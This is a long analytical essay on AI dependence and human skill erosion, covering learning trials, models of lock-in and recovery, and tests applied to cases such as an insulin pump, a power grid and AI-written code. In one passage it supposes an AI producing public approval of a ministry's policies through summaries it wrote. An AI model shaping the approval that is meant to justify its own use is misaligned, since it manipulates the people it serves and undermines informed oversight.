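Tests before and after AI takes over the work can detect a decline in skill among the hospital network's eight former planners. The newer nurses never learned to plan, so only a comparison with nurses trained elsewhere would show what they lack. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) distinguishes skills people already have from skills they are still forming, and most of the randomised evidence concerns skills still being formed.

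The most cited trial took place in a Turkish high school. Bastani and colleagues (2025) had maths classes practise with no AI, with a plain version of GPT-4, or with a tutor version that gave hints prepared with teachers and was instructed not to reveal the answer. The students then took an exam in the same session without AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, the plain version raised practice scores by 0.137 and the tutor version by 0.361. On the exam, the plain-version group scored 0.054 lower than the group that had practised without AI, and the tutor group scored about the same as the group that had practised without AI.

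The plain version may not have caused the harm that made the trial famous. Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues reanalysed the data with methods suited to a trial of only 44 classrooms, and the confidence interval for the exam effect widened to between −0.124 and 0.015. Six of the thirteen classrooms with the plain version had teachers who taught no class in another group of the trial, so the AI's effect is hard to separate from the teacher's. Without an adjustment for teachers, the estimated harm falls to 0.020.

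The large gain in practice holds up in the reanalysis, but it still doesn't carry over to the exam. The tutor version raised practice performance the most, yet it improved exam scores by at most 0.033, if the confidence interval is right. Someone who saw only the practice sheets would have thought these students were far ahead. The exam came minutes after the practice, so the trial can't show what the students knew a month later.

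Anthropic's experiment on coding found a clearer loss. Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 software engineers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, some with an AI assistant and some without. On a quiz taken right afterwards without AI, the engineers who had used the assistant averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent, a gap of 0.74 standard deviations. The engineers with the assistant also did not finish the tasks significantly faster. Screen recordings suggested that engineers who asked the AI to explain things learned about as much as those who worked alone, while those who handed it the task learned least. As in the fraction experiment, though, participants chose how to use the AI. The sample is small, and an hour with a new library is very different from years of building software, but coding is the kind of work that AIs now do most.

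Other trials found that AI helped people learn. Contractor and Reyes, in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), gave some of 211 students access to AI during a study session and then tested everyone without it. The AI group scored 0.27 standard deviations higher, and a smaller advantage remained a week later. Students with AI access were also more likely to break the rules of the first test. Excluding rule-breakers gives a gain of 0.15 to 0.27, depending on how rule-breaking is defined. Again, the students who had asked for explanations did well, while those who had used the AI to write text for them lost their advantage once they had to work without it. Lira and colleagues likewise found that people wrote better on their own after practicing with AI. In an experiment with 117 people, by contrast, ChatGPT improved the essays but made no detectable difference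 to what the writers had learned.

These results conflict less than they seem to, because people learn more when an AI explains a subject than when it does the exercise for them. The trials can't establish which kind of help people will choose over years, when they have a deadline and nobody is going to test them.

*When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) searched the 2018 to 2025 practice records of 10,419 competitive programmers for patterns that resemble AI use. Ordinary users of the practice site improved more slowly the more strongly they showed these patterns, but there was no such relation among users linked to teams for elite contests. Those contests forbid AI, so qualifying for them may select people who use AI to practise more and screen out those who use it to practise less. This evidence is tentative, because the researchers could only infer who used AI, and programmers who were losing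 interest might show the same patterns. If this explanation of the difference is right, though, exams that forbid AI help even before people take them, by giving people a reason to keep learning.

There is almost no evidence on how AI affects the skills of medical trainees. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* combines five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and finds that AI helps these doctors detect adenomas while they are using it. It names their unaided performance after training as the priority for research. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, compared doctors trained with and without AI, and those trained with it did better in their later colonoscopies, but the study included only six doctors.

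Recoverability depends most directly on whether people ever acquired the skills. A network whose staff have all forgotten how to plan needs refresher courses, but one whose staff never learned needs teachers, a curriculum, and somebody who remembers the work. Staff who never learned to plan would also give the AI a less meaningful endorsement.

### Removals outside the laboratory

Workplaces seldom remove software that works, so there are few cases to study. *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila et al., 2023) describes an accounting firm that dropped the program it used to manage clients' fixed assets. Accountants who had relied on the program for years discovered that they no longer understood the task well enough to do it themselves. Managers and staff had mostly not noticed the erosion while the program ran. The program was conventional automation, and the study is a history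 of one firm with no test scores, so it doesn't show how much skill the accountants lost. It is still the closest published parallel to the hospital network's position, and it is evidence against the idea that experienced people will notice their own decline in time to stop it. The firm failed on retained ability, and it learned how hard it would be to do without the program only after deciding to drop it.

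Aviation has the longest record. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), whom Budzyń and colleagues cite in support of their own result, had airline pilots fly an approach by hand in a simulator. Short-haul pilots, who land far more often, flew it more accurately than long-haul pilots. Recent practice is the obvious explanation, though the pilots were not randomly assigned to their routes. In an experiment with sixteen airline pilots, Casner and colleagues (2014) found that manual skills held up better than mental skills. Pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft, though sometimes rustily. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without the moving map and recognising that an instrument had failed. Those who followed the flight attentively while the automation flew seemed to keep more of these mental skills.

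That last finding is encouraging for the network's eight planners, provided they work through each morning's plan rather than just approve it. It also suggests that a drill should test whether staff can understand the state of the wards, since they will probably still know how to fill in a rota. Airlines can require regular simulator sessions because regulators demand them and every competitor pays for them too, but few hospitals have an equivalent for bed planning.

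When Italy's data-protection authority forced ChatGPT offline in the country in spring 2023, Kreitmeir and Raschky compared the output of programmers there with that of programmers elsewhere in Europe. In their first analysis, of about 8,000 users of the code-sharing site GitHub, Italian output fell by roughly half for two working days and then recovered. In a later analysis of more than 36,000 users, experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, while less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code.

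Many Italians probably went back to ChatGPT by another route during the ban, because their use of tools for getting round internet blocks rose at the same time. The service was also only four months old, which is hardly long enough for anyone to forget how to program. The quick rebound is therefore not evidence that skills returned. The ban does show that giving up a technology is easy when the technology is new and the interruption is short. The diary study by Oh and colleagues has similar limits, since it followed ten volunteers for four days. There seems to be no comparable study of an organisation that lost its AI agents after they had done most of its work for a year or more.

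### Whether lost skills come back

There is almost no direct evidence on relearning after AI use. None of these studies followed people who had measurably lost a skill to AI until they got it back. The Norwegian trial comes closest, but it found no loss to recover from. Contractor and Reyes retested people a week later to see whether their gains would last. The trials by Bastani, Liu, and Shen and their colleagues all ended within minutes of the AI's removal.

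Older research on memory gives some hope that faded skills can be relearned quickly. In 1885 Hermann Ebbinghaus reported that he could relearn lists of nonsense syllables in less time than he had first needed, even when he thought he had forgotten them. Psychologists have since found such savings for many other tasks. If they apply to bed planning, the eight planners should need less time to regain their old standard than they once needed to reach it, but the newer nurses would not have this advantage.

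The uncertainty makes a large difference to the network's decision. If the benefit and the deficit are each 35 patients a day, the AI must run for half the recovery time to make up for the shortfall, by the earlier break-even formula. The recovery time of 548 days was an assumption.

| Time to recover | Treatments lost on the way back | Days of AI use that make up for them |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months (90 days) | 1,575 | 45 |
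| 18 months (548 days) | 9,590 | 274 |
| 10 years (3,650 days) | 63,875 | 1,825 |

The board can't tell from the experiments which row it is in. If the planners have merely become inattentive, as some of the endoscopists may have, three months could be more than enough time to recover their skills. If most of them have retired, even ten years might be too short. The test of whether people could regain what they gave up therefore has the weakest evidence behind it, although the network could start collecting some tomorrow by timing how long it takes to retrain two planners and two newer nurses.

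Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which each doctor works for a period with AI and a period without, in random order. To measure recovery, researchers would also have to keep testing doctors after the AI was removed, for example at one week, one month and six months, and include a group that never used it. The trial would have to follow enough years of AI use for skills to fade, and by then few hospitals may want to give up the AI for an experiment. *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption* (Lambiotte, 2026) presents a mathematical model in which the speed of relearning helps determine whether a population that relies on AI can return to working without it.

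## Why a group may be unable to go back when each member could

If the network retrained two planners and timed them, its board would learn something about whether its own staff could recover. A health service with hundreds of such networks would learn less from such a test, because every network might be able to retrain its planners, yet none might do so. Individual recoverability is the ability of one person or organisation to regain, with enough practice, what it gave up. Collective recoverability also depends on whether enough members will keep practising while everyone around them uses AI.

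Lambiotte shows how a group can fail to recover even though every member could. In the model, skill grows with practice and erodes with AI use, and people tend to copy peers who are doing better.

### How copying can trap people who could all relearn

Everyone in the model does the same task, with or without AI. Without AI, a person's work is worth their skill, s, which runs from 0 to 1. With AI, it is worth b, however skilled the person is. Skill changes at the rate

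λ(1 − s) for someone working without AI

−λs for someone using AI

In the default case, λ is 0.2 per time unit, where one unit is the average time between a person's reviews of how they work (Lambiotte's example is a week). Someone who had lost all skill and then stopped using AI would regain a skill level of 0.6 after 4.6 units and 0.9 after 11.5. Everyone in the model therefore passes a test of individual recoverability.

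At each review, a person looks at one randomly chosen peer. If the peer works the other way, the person switches with probability

½ + 0.4 × (peer's payoff − own payoff)

so they copy a peer who earns 0.5 more 70 percent of the time. They look at what the peer earns now, and do not consider what they would earn themselves after switching. An AI user who copies an expert gets the value of their own eroded skill, which may be close to nothing.

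In a population of experts, everyone earns 1. A single AI user among them earns b, so AI use spreads only if b is greater than 1.

The way back is harder. Suppose everyone uses AI and has lost their skill, and one person, a holdout, stops. At first the holdout earns almost nothing and is tempted to return to AI. The longer they last, the more they earn and the more likely others are to copy them, but each person who does so also starts with almost no skill. If a holdout's average skill while holding out is s̄, the number of people they convert before giving up is

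[1 + 0.8(s̄ − b)] / [1 + 0.8(b − s̄)]

The number of converts per holdout is more than one only if the average skill, s̄, is greater than b. For b = 0.6, Lambiotte's formulas give an average stay of about 1.6 time units, an average skill of 0.26 and 0.57 converts per holdout, so the movement dies out. Anyone who lasted 4.6 time units would earn more than the AI users.

In the default case, holdouts can spread only if b is below about 0.32. If people relearn twice as fast, the threshold rises to 0.49. Lambiotte checked this by placing 20 holdouts among 10,000 AI users. The holdouts' chance of leading the population back from AI use disappeared as b rose from 0.30 to 0.34.

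When b is between 0.32 and 1, a population of experts stays expert and a population of AI users keeps using AI. At b = 0.6, the AI users each earn 0.6, although they could each earn 1 if they were all experts. Their net benefit is −0.4 and their dependence deficit is 1. A one-day shutdown would show only the withdrawal loss of 0.6, which managers might take as proof of how useful the AI is.

An authority could end the trap by making everyone stop at once. People would then earn less than before for 4.6 units of time and make up the lost earnings after about 11. The trap therefore describes a profession or a market better than a single hospital network whose board can give orders. By this measure, the trap does no harm if b stays above 1, because people then have nothing better to return to.

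### How a temporary advantage becomes permanent

Experts would not adopt an AI worth 0.6 without some outside push. Lambiotte temporarily raised this value, b, from 0.6 to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then lowered it again. People also chose at random in 2 percent of their reviews, so that there were always a few AI users to copy. After a boost of 15 time units, every simulated population went back to working without AI. After 16 units, 30 percent of the populations kept using AI, and after 17 or more, all of them did for the remaining 400 units of the simulation. If a unit is a week, a four-month discount is enough. When people chose at random in only 0.5 percent of reviews, the boost had to last about 24 units because adoption started more slowly.

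The speed of forgetting affects how easily a population gets into this position, but not the threshold for getting out.

| Speed of forgetting | AI payoff below which people return | Share of AI users that tips the population, at b = 0.6 | Boost that locks it in, in time units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half the default | 0.32 | 71% | 21 |
| Default | 0.32 | 59% | 16 |
| Twice the default | 0.32 | 48% | 13 |

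A fully dependent population has already lost its skill, so it no longer matters how fast that happened. The holdout starts from zero, and only the speed of relearning decides how much skill they have before they give up. Forgetting matters earlier, while some people still work without AI. Many of them have used it before, and the faster they forgot, the less they now earn and the less likely others are to join them. (The tipping shares apply to populations whose skills have had time to adjust to their AI use, and leave out random choices.)

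A health service that wants to be able to go back should therefore invest in fast retraining. AI tools that keep their users mentally engaged slow forgetting, which in this model gives the service more time before it is locked in, but they do little to help a service that is already locked in.

### The same averages with opposite outcomes

Suppose a country has 1,000 hospital planners, of whom 700 use AI, and 600 of the 1,000 could still plan without it. Adoption is 0.7 and average skill is 0.6. These averages leave open which planners have the skill:

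- If all 300 planners who work without AI are skilled, along with 300 of the AI users, the model predicts that everyone will eventually return to working without AI.
- If only 60 of those 300 are skilled, along with 540 of the AI users, it predicts that everyone will end up using AI.

In both cases b is 0.6. The outcomes differ because people judge unaided work by those who are doing it. In the second country, most of the people working unaided do it badly, and the skilled AI users lose their ability to work without AI before they have a reason to use it. Lambiotte estimates that a unit of skill contributes about three times as much to a return to unaided work if the person who has it works without AI.

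Averages still help predict the outcome. In simulations starting from 70 percent adoption, predictions based on average skill alone were correct 86 percent of the time, compared with 71 percent for always guessing the more common outcome. Using the average skill of each group and the spread of skill among non-users raised accuracy to about 97 percent. The spread matters because the least skilled non-users tend to switch to AI first, which raises the average skill of those who remain.

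*Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026) presents a similar model, developed independently, and shows another way averages mislead. In its simulations, one population could consist mostly of people of middling skill and another mostly of experts and people with hardly any skill left, even though adoption and average skill were about the same in both. When people often switch between working with and without AI, their skill levels stay similar, but the group is more easily locked in. When they keep to one way of working, the group can return more easily, but its skill ends up concentrated in a few people.

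A health service should therefore test unaided skill separately among those who use AI and those who don't, and report the spread as well as the average. It also needs to test its newest staff. The newer nurses in the hospital network are a cohort that has stopped learning, and *The Capability Transfer* (2026) argues for regular tests without AI because such a cohort does not show up in any individual's output.

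### The enrichment paradox and practice quotas

A more alarming model comes from Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*. They assume that people need some skill in order to learn more, so relearning is slowest for those who have lost most. H is people's capability and D is the share of tasks they delegate to AI, both between 0 and 1. Capability changes at the rate

α(H + 0.01)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

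where α is the speed of learning and β the speed of forgetting. People delegate more when the AI's capability, K, exceeds their own, and when others around them delegate.

Park and colleagues simulated groups of 100 people who started with a capability of about 0.8. When the AI's capability, K, was below 0.80, people kept most of their own. When K was 0.85, their capability fell to 0.59, and when K was 0.90, it fell to 0.16. A slightly better AI can therefore leave people far less capable. Park and colleagues put the critical threshold at about 0.85, where the decline is steepest, and found it between roughly 0.82 and 0.92 under other settings.

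That figure probably depends heavily on the starting point. People who start at 0.8 have little reason to delegate to an AI below 0.8, so we would expect a collapse just above that level. In the equations without random events, a fully skilled population stays skilled until K reaches 1. A population that has lost its skill stays dependent at any K, even zero, because social pressure in this model only pushes people towards delegating. Lambiotte's AI users would abandon an AI worth less than 0.32, but users in this model would keep using a worthless one.

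Park and colleagues also write that a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries to recover. Their estimates of the recovery time, 78 and about 2,000 time units, are far apart. Solving their equation with their default settings gives about 92 units for capability to rise from zero to half its full level if nobody uses AI. Under full delegation, people lose half their capability in about 23 units. Recovery therefore takes about four times as long as the loss, which is serious but far from irreversible.

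They then tested practice quotas, which make people do a fixed share of tasks without AI. With K at 0.90, the results were:

| Share of tasks without AI | Final capability |
|---|---|
| No quota | 0.16 |
| 10% | 0.22 |
| 20% | 0.31 |
| 30% | 0.42 |
| 40% | 0.53 |

The paper's headline result is that a 20 percent quota preserves 92 percent more capability. That is correct, but the baseline is 0.16, so people end at about 0.31. They still lose most of the 0.8 they began with and fall below 0.5, Park and colleagues' threshold for resilience. Only the 40 percent quota keeps them above that threshold.

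Planning without AI one day in five would reduce the hospital network's treatments by an average of 7 a day if the staff could treat 105 patients unaided, and by 14 if they could treat only 70. Seven treatments is a fifth of the AI's net benefit. The network would also have to raise its quota of days without AI as the AI improves, because *Managing the Human Fallback* (2026) uses a model to confirm Bainbridge's point that more reliable automation calls for more practice.

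A quota spreads practice across everybody. Leaving a few planners or one whole hospital without AI may work better, because skill counts for more among non-users in Lambiotte's model. The people working without AI would also keep more skill than colleagues who practised one day in five. However, everyone else would then depend on a few experts, which is the concentration that Frigerio and colleagues describe.

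Individual hospitals may also drop a quota if their neighbours get better results without one. Zhong, Eisenmann and colleagues (2026), in *Group Selection as a Safeguard Against AI Substitution*, modelled a related problem in creative work. When people copied successful individuals, more of them came to use AI to produce most of a piece, although groups that used it only for advice did better after 18 generations. Advice-only use could win when groups competed with each other and had strong boundaries between them. A health regulator that required the same quota everywhere would remove the temptation to drop it.

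### What the models assume

Lambiotte's main model and *The enrichment paradox* both assume that once people use AI, their own skill adds nothing to the result. There are good reasons to doubt this. Brookings' *Borrowed expertise* argues that today's experts get so much out of AI because long careers taught them what to ask and where a confident answer is likely to be wrong. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) divides AI's effect on productivity into a part that does not depend on the worker's expertise and a part that grows with it.

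Lambiotte tested a version in which AI users also benefit from some of their skill. In one setting, the range of AI payoffs at which a population can get stuck in either state was 0.24 wide when skill added nothing. It shrank to 0.14 when a fifth of the user's skill counted, and to 0.05 when two fifths did.

The range shrinks because experts adopt AI sooner, so the change is less reassuring than it looks. In the simplest version of the model, where payoffs only slightly influence whom people copy, counting two fifths of skill toward an AI user's earnings lowers the payoff at which experts adopt from 1 to about 0.71, while the threshold of return stays at about 0.29. Suppose b is 0.8. An expert who adopts the AI earns 1.2 at first, so others follow. Then their skill erodes, and they all end up earning 0.8, down from 1. Even without a temporary discount, an AI that works best for experts can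 therefore leave a whole profession worse off, unless using it also maintains their expertise.

The people in these models are also shortsighted. Holdouts give up because they consider only what they earn today, and in Lambiotte's simplest version a patient person could escape alone. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) finds that people who look ahead put in more effort than shortsighted ones, but still reduce their effort as AI help increases. Patience also helps less if working like everyone else has its own advantages. For example, if a hospital stopped using its AI, neighbouring hospitals might no longer accept transfers it arranged by telephone. *The Human-AI Delegation-Verification Dilemma* (2026) includes an advantage of this kind in its model and finds that adopting AI can remain sensible for each person while results get worse for all.

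How long people stick with a choice matters a great deal. Let ρ be the time a choice typically lasts divided by the time skill takes to adapt. If people relearn as fast as they forget, and payoffs influence copying only slightly, the threshold of return is

ρ / (1 + ρ)

as a fraction of what an expert earns. Frigerio and colleagues note that researchers could estimate ρ from records of AI use and measurements of skill loss. Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, fitted a curve to a review of 53 older studies and found that unused cognitive skills lose half their strength in about 48 days. With that figure, people whose choices last a week have a ρ of 0.1 and would return only if the AI's payoff fell below 0.09. For choices that last six months, ρ is 2.6 and the threshold is 0.72.

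Lock-in through copying is therefore a greater danger for habits that people change from week to week, such as using a chatbot, than for hospitals that sign contracts for years. The network in the example has an unaided output that ranges from 70 patients a day without practice to 105 with it. If there were many such networks and ρ were 0.4, as in Lambiotte's default case, they would go back only once the AI let them treat fewer than about 80 patients a day. If ρ were 6, they would go back once that number fell below 100, so they would keep an inferior AI over a much narrower range. Contracts, lost records and closed offices could still keep them from going back, but a single network can assess those obstacles for itself.

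No one has measured any of these thresholds. Lambiotte did not calibrate the model to data, and it assumes that people are identical and equally likely to meet. Park and colleagues fitted their forgetting rate to four published findings, including the drop in detection in the Polish colonoscopy study and the exam results from the Turkish high school. Each fit uses one observation to set one number, so it can't test the model, and the doubts about those studies also apply to the fits.

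Park and colleagues also fitted their model to 102 average maths scores from 15 countries between 2003 and 2022, and it matched them closely with only three adjustable numbers. But they used internet access to represent delegation, the scores all predate ChatGPT, and much else changed in schools over those two decades. They acknowledge that the evidence supports their rates of skill loss but not the existence of a threshold. Other models also produce tipping points, including the one in *Large-Language Models as a Cognitive Virus* (2026), which treats AI use as spreading like an infection. The agreement between these models is weak evidence for a tipping point, because they include similar feedback between using AI and needing it.

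Krakauer doubts that individuals are as free to return as they are in Lambiotte's model. In his own model, one person can get stuck without copying anyone, because losing skill makes the tool more tempting. Competence in this model collapses when the tool is available more than about 87 percent of the time, and returns only when availability falls below about 38 percent. He calls individual and collective lock-in "the same phenomenon at two scales", but rates the evidence for two stable states as moderate and indirect.

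To find out which description fits its staff better, the hospital network could retrain its two planners and two newer nurses, then let them choose each week whether to use the AI and record how long they went without it. If they went back to it within days even when no colleagues around them were using it, copying would not be the main obstacle. If they went back only when their colleagues had AI, the network would have to retrain people in groups.

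## Cases on which the tests give opposite verdicts

The hospital network does badly on several tests at once. If the tests always agreed, or if passing one guaranteed passing another, the board could apply fewer of them.

A case can fail any one of the four tests while passing the other three. One possible case that passes test A and fails test B is enough to show that A does not imply B, even if the case is invented. Four tests make twelve such pairs, counting A to B and B to A separately. Four cases cover all twelve if each fails a different test and passes the other three, because each case then covers three pairs.

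The verdicts depend on thresholds, so the cases below use fixed ones:

- Retained ability: if the AI stopped tonight, the people on hand could keep everyone safe without it.
- Exit: within a month of deciding to leave, people could withdraw the AI or switch to another at a bearable cost.
- Recoverability: within two years, and at a price they could afford, people could regain whatever they would have had without the AI and might have reason to want.
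- Endorsement: the people affected approve after informed and uncoerced thought.

| Case | Retained ability | Exit | Recoverability | Endorsement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insulin pump | Fail | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Power grid | Pass | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Policy drafting | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass, unless the AI shaped the approval |
| Companion app | Pass | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| Codebase | Uncertain | Pass by switching, fail by withdrawal | Uncertain | Uncertain |

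The insulin pump passes the exit test but fails on retained ability, the only test it fails. For any other pair of tests, a case that fails only one of the four likewise gives opposite verdicts. The table also shows that passing any three tests does not guarantee passing the fourth. It does not measure how often the tests disagree in practice, and several of its entries are open to dispute.

### An insulin pump and a power grid

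A woman with type 1 diabetes wears an automatic pump that checks her blood sugar every five minutes and adjusts her insulin. She hasn't worked out her own doses for eight years, and she lives alone, two hours from a hospital. The pump holds only fast-acting insulin, so if it stops tonight, she could be seriously ill by morning. If she guesses at an injection, she could take too much. She therefore fails the test of retained ability.

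A nurse could retrain the pump user in a week, after which she would do about as well as if she had never had a pump. But as Margondai and colleagues point out, even quick relearning comes too late in urgent work, where the delay is the failure. She can give up her current pump within a month, because she can take lessons or order another company's pump while the old one still works. She knows all this and would choose the pump again, so she passes the other three tests.

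The tests give opposite verdicts because the pump replaced an ability she had, working out her own mealtime doses. It also added one that nobody ever had, adjusting insulin while asleep. If she had kept working out her mealtime doses and used the pump only at night, she would pass all four tests.

Whether the woman fails the retained-ability test depends on who must have the ability. Thousands of nurses can work out a dose, and she may be safe if one of them answers the phone at three in the morning. She passes the exit test only because she can plan her departure. If the test required people to stop immediately and without a replacement, passing it would nearly guarantee passing the retained-ability test as worded above, since a night without the AI is hardly bearable if someone comes to serious harm. Even then, it would not guarantee every kind of retained ability, because people might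 still be unable to notice the AI's mistakes while it was running.

In another hypothetical case, an AI runs a country's power grid by adjusting power plants, batteries and thousands of wind and solar sites many times a second. No operator could do that, so the operators lost no skill when the AI took it on. They still practise restarting the grid and rationing power, and could do both immediately. But the grid company has put its older plants, which people can run, into storage. Without the AI, the remaining plants could meet only 75 percent of demand.

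Suppose hospitals, waterworks and other essential services account for 15 percent of demand and stay on. Everyone else would have to share 60 units of power where they now use 85, so the average household would be cut off for

(1 − 60/85) × 24 ≈ 7 hours a day.

The company would need eleven months to bring the old plants back, and the only other supplier would need two years to build and certify a replacement AI. The grid therefore fails the exit test but passes the recoverability test. Households knew about this risk after a public inquiry and approved the AI because it cut their bills by a fifth.

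The tests disagree here partly because no rival supplier can provide a quick replacement, and partly because the company decides whether to keep the AI while the loss falls on other people. The company might survive losing a quarter of its sales for eleven months. If only its own losses counted, the grid might pass the exit test even though households had no power.

Whether this case passes the test of retained ability is also debatable, since power cuts this long in a cold winter could kill people. But the operators know what to do. They have too few power plants, and more training would not fix that.

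The company could also bring the old plants back first and then withdraw the AI without power cuts. The grid might pass the exit test if the limit were a year instead of a month. A short limit makes sense if exit is meant to protect people from an AI that has started doing harm, because eleven months is a long time to leave such an AI in charge of the power. Even if both tests had the same time limit, exit could be too expensive when recovery is affordable. Bills would rise permanently by a quarter after withdrawal. That increase is a cost of exit, but it doesn't count against recoverability, because people would have been paying those bills anyway if the AI had never been introduced.

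### A companion app and a government's policies

A man spends two hours every evening with a companion app, an AI that acts as a friend. He still sees his human friends at weekends and gets on with them as well as ever. He can delete the app in ten seconds, and after two weeks without it he would feel no worse than if he had never used it. But he has deleted it twice and reinstalled it within days. When he reflects on his evenings, he wishes he spent them differently, so his use of the app fails only the endorsement test.

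The man may not pass the exit test after all. Most people could endure two lonely weeks, but he hasn't managed to. If being able to leave includes having the willpower, he fails this test too. The tests would still give opposite results for a woman who could stop tomorrow without a struggle, but who has never asked herself whether she wants to and would be dismayed if she did. Rival suppliers don't help either of them. The man could switch to another app in a minute and spend the same two hours with it, which would satisfy the exit test without solving his problem.

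He chose the app and bears the loss himself, so there is a strong case for letting his considered judgement decide the matter. His approval in the moment is weaker evidence, because the app influences it every evening.

The tests are harder to separate in actual conversations. Some users in *Who's in Charge?* had Claude write their romantic messages word for word, with emojis and instructions on how many hours to wait before sending. They kept coming back for more, in conversations of 50 to more than 100 exchanges, without learning to write their own, so they may have failed the test of retained ability as well. The two tests can still give opposite verdicts, since someone who writes excellent love letters may send one that does not express their values.

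Some users called the AI "Master" and asked its permission for everyday decisions. Someone who reads only the transcript can't tell whether such a user would endorse the arrangement.

In the policy case, a transport ministry uses an AI to draft its policies, and 80 percent of the public approves of this. The ministry's staff still write one policy in five without the AI. The ministry has contracts with three suppliers and could switch between them, or go back to drafting everything itself, within a month. It used to consult 300 local boards, whose members knew which bus a village could not do without, but it closed them because the AI can read comments from every citizen. Rebuilding boards with the same knowledge and public trust would take more than two years.

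The ministry passes the tests for retained ability and exit but fails the one for recoverability. Unlike an eradicated disease, the boards might be worth bringing back, for instance if the AI turned out to neglect villages that send in few comments.

Whether the change passes the endorsement test depends on how people came to approve of it. Their approval counts if they heard the case for keeping the boards from newspapers and former members and still preferred the AI. If they know about the change only from summaries the AI wrote, the AI may have produced the approval that is supposed to justify the change. The first case is enough to show that a change can pass the endorsement test and still fail the recoverability test.

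Yao would dispute the ministry's pass on retained ability if citizens could not reach anyone able to explain a policy, even though the ministry's staff can draft one. Yao's definition of capacity also includes being able to refuse an automated process, leave it and rebuild the practice it replaced. Under that definition, passing the test of retained ability would largely imply passing the tests of exit and recoverability. The tests are independent only if each is kept narrow, which also makes it easier to see what has gone wrong when a case fails one.

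Yao adds that an opt-out is not real if it brings delay, worse service or suspicion. A citizen who asks for a human official might wait six weeks for an answer that the AI gives in a day. The ministry can stop using the AI without serious harm, but the citizen may not be able to.

### Code that AI mostly wrote

The codebase is the only case in the table that already exists, and it has the most uncertain entries. Claude wrote more than 90 percent of the contributions to Anthropic's codebase in September 2026, according to the company's stock-market filing, as summarised in Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. The filing also reports that daily code volume per engineer in the third quarter was over 45 times the 2024 level. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude's share of merged code was more than 80 percent in May 2026,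 up from the low single digits before February 2025.

Pichai (2026), in *Cloud Next '26*, reported that AI generated 75 percent of Google's new code by April 2026, with engineers approving it, up from 50 percent the previous autumn. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) instead measures effort, and reports that in mid-August AI agents did 3.1 eight-hour days of work for each day worked by the people in the company's research organisation. Thubron, in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written*, lists lower shares at other companies, such as more than 65 percent of new code at Snap and 20 to 30 percent in some Microsoft projects. He warns that the figures are not always comparable, because some companies count new code and others count shipped code or any work that AI assisted.

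Anthropic's figures also need care. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the filing does not define a "contribution" or give the amount of code that reaches users without human editing. If an engineer still wrote as much by hand as in 2024, that would be only about 2 percent (1/45) of the volume an engineer now contributes. But volume is a poor guide to value, and Anthropic itself thinks an earlier figure, an eightfold rise by the second quarter, almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

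The test of retained ability depends mainly on whether engineers could find and repair a serious fault without AI. An engineer who could read four times as much code as the average engineer wrote in 2024 would get through less than a tenth of what an engineer now contributes. One employee quoted by Anthropic had written no code for about five months. Another described days when everything breaks and "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". These two remarks are not a measurement, but they describe the situation the test is meant to detect.

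Much of the checking is automated too. About 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any one time in August, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. The company screens every action they take, which meant more than a billion decisions that month, too many for people to make by hand. An AI reviewer also reads each proposed code change, and Anthropic found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on the company's website.

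On the other hand, people still steer much of the longer work. OpenAI found that people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The Business Times reports that Claude led 26 percent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August but did none of it fully autonomously. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic does not expect Claude to be able to build successive frontier models safely without meaningful human oversight or understanding. The company therefore accepts that people must keep some of their ability. None of these sources describes a trial in which engineers repaired such a codebase without AI, so the entry remains uncertain.

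The verdict in the exit entry is split because rival suppliers exist. Jacobs, in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, reports that some teams at Google DeepMind use Anthropic's coding tool alongside Google's own models. A team that already uses both could presumably drop either without much trouble. Other companies may find it harder. PitchBook's *Anthropic* (2026), an analysis for investors, argues that Anthropic's tool is built so deeply into customers' testing and compliance procedures that replacing the model does not remove the tool. It does not measure the cost of switching, though the Pentagon had similar trouble with everything it had built around Claude.

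Withdrawal would be far harder. An engineer working at the 2024 rate would need more than eleven years to produce as much code as an engineer contributed in the third quarter of 2026. Losing some of that code would matter little, and some would never have been written without AI. In April, Claude made over 800 fixes that greatly reduced one kind of error. The supervising engineer thought this work would have taken a person four years. Losing the ability to make such fixes would be a loss of benefit, while being unable to maintain the code Claude has already written would be a dependence deficit.

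Some early signs about recoverability come from OpenAI, where several teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as researchers took their problems to AI agents, and one team stopped its sessions to work on other improvements. The hospital network's planning office closed for similar reasons. OpenAI could restart the sessions next week while it still has the experts, but that may be harder once most of its researchers have learned the job with AI.

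As for endorsement, one Anthropic employee said asking Claude was faster than asking a colleague for help but regarded each request to Claude as a lost chance to work with someone. The software's users are also affected, and few of them can judge how the company maintains it.

### Which disagreements evidence can settle

People who disagree about these cases may disagree about the facts, about the baseline, or about what matters.

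| Question | Kind of disagreement |
|---|---|
| Could the engineers repair a serious fault without AI? | Facts |
| Would the man feel better after a month without the app? | Facts |
| Did the AI's summaries raise approval of the ministry's policies? | Facts |
| Should the woman compare her pump with injections, or with a pump and regular practice? | Baseline |
| Should a company compare its codebase with code written by hand, or by a rival's AI? | Baseline |
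| Is eleven months too long to wait before leaving the grid's AI? | What matters |
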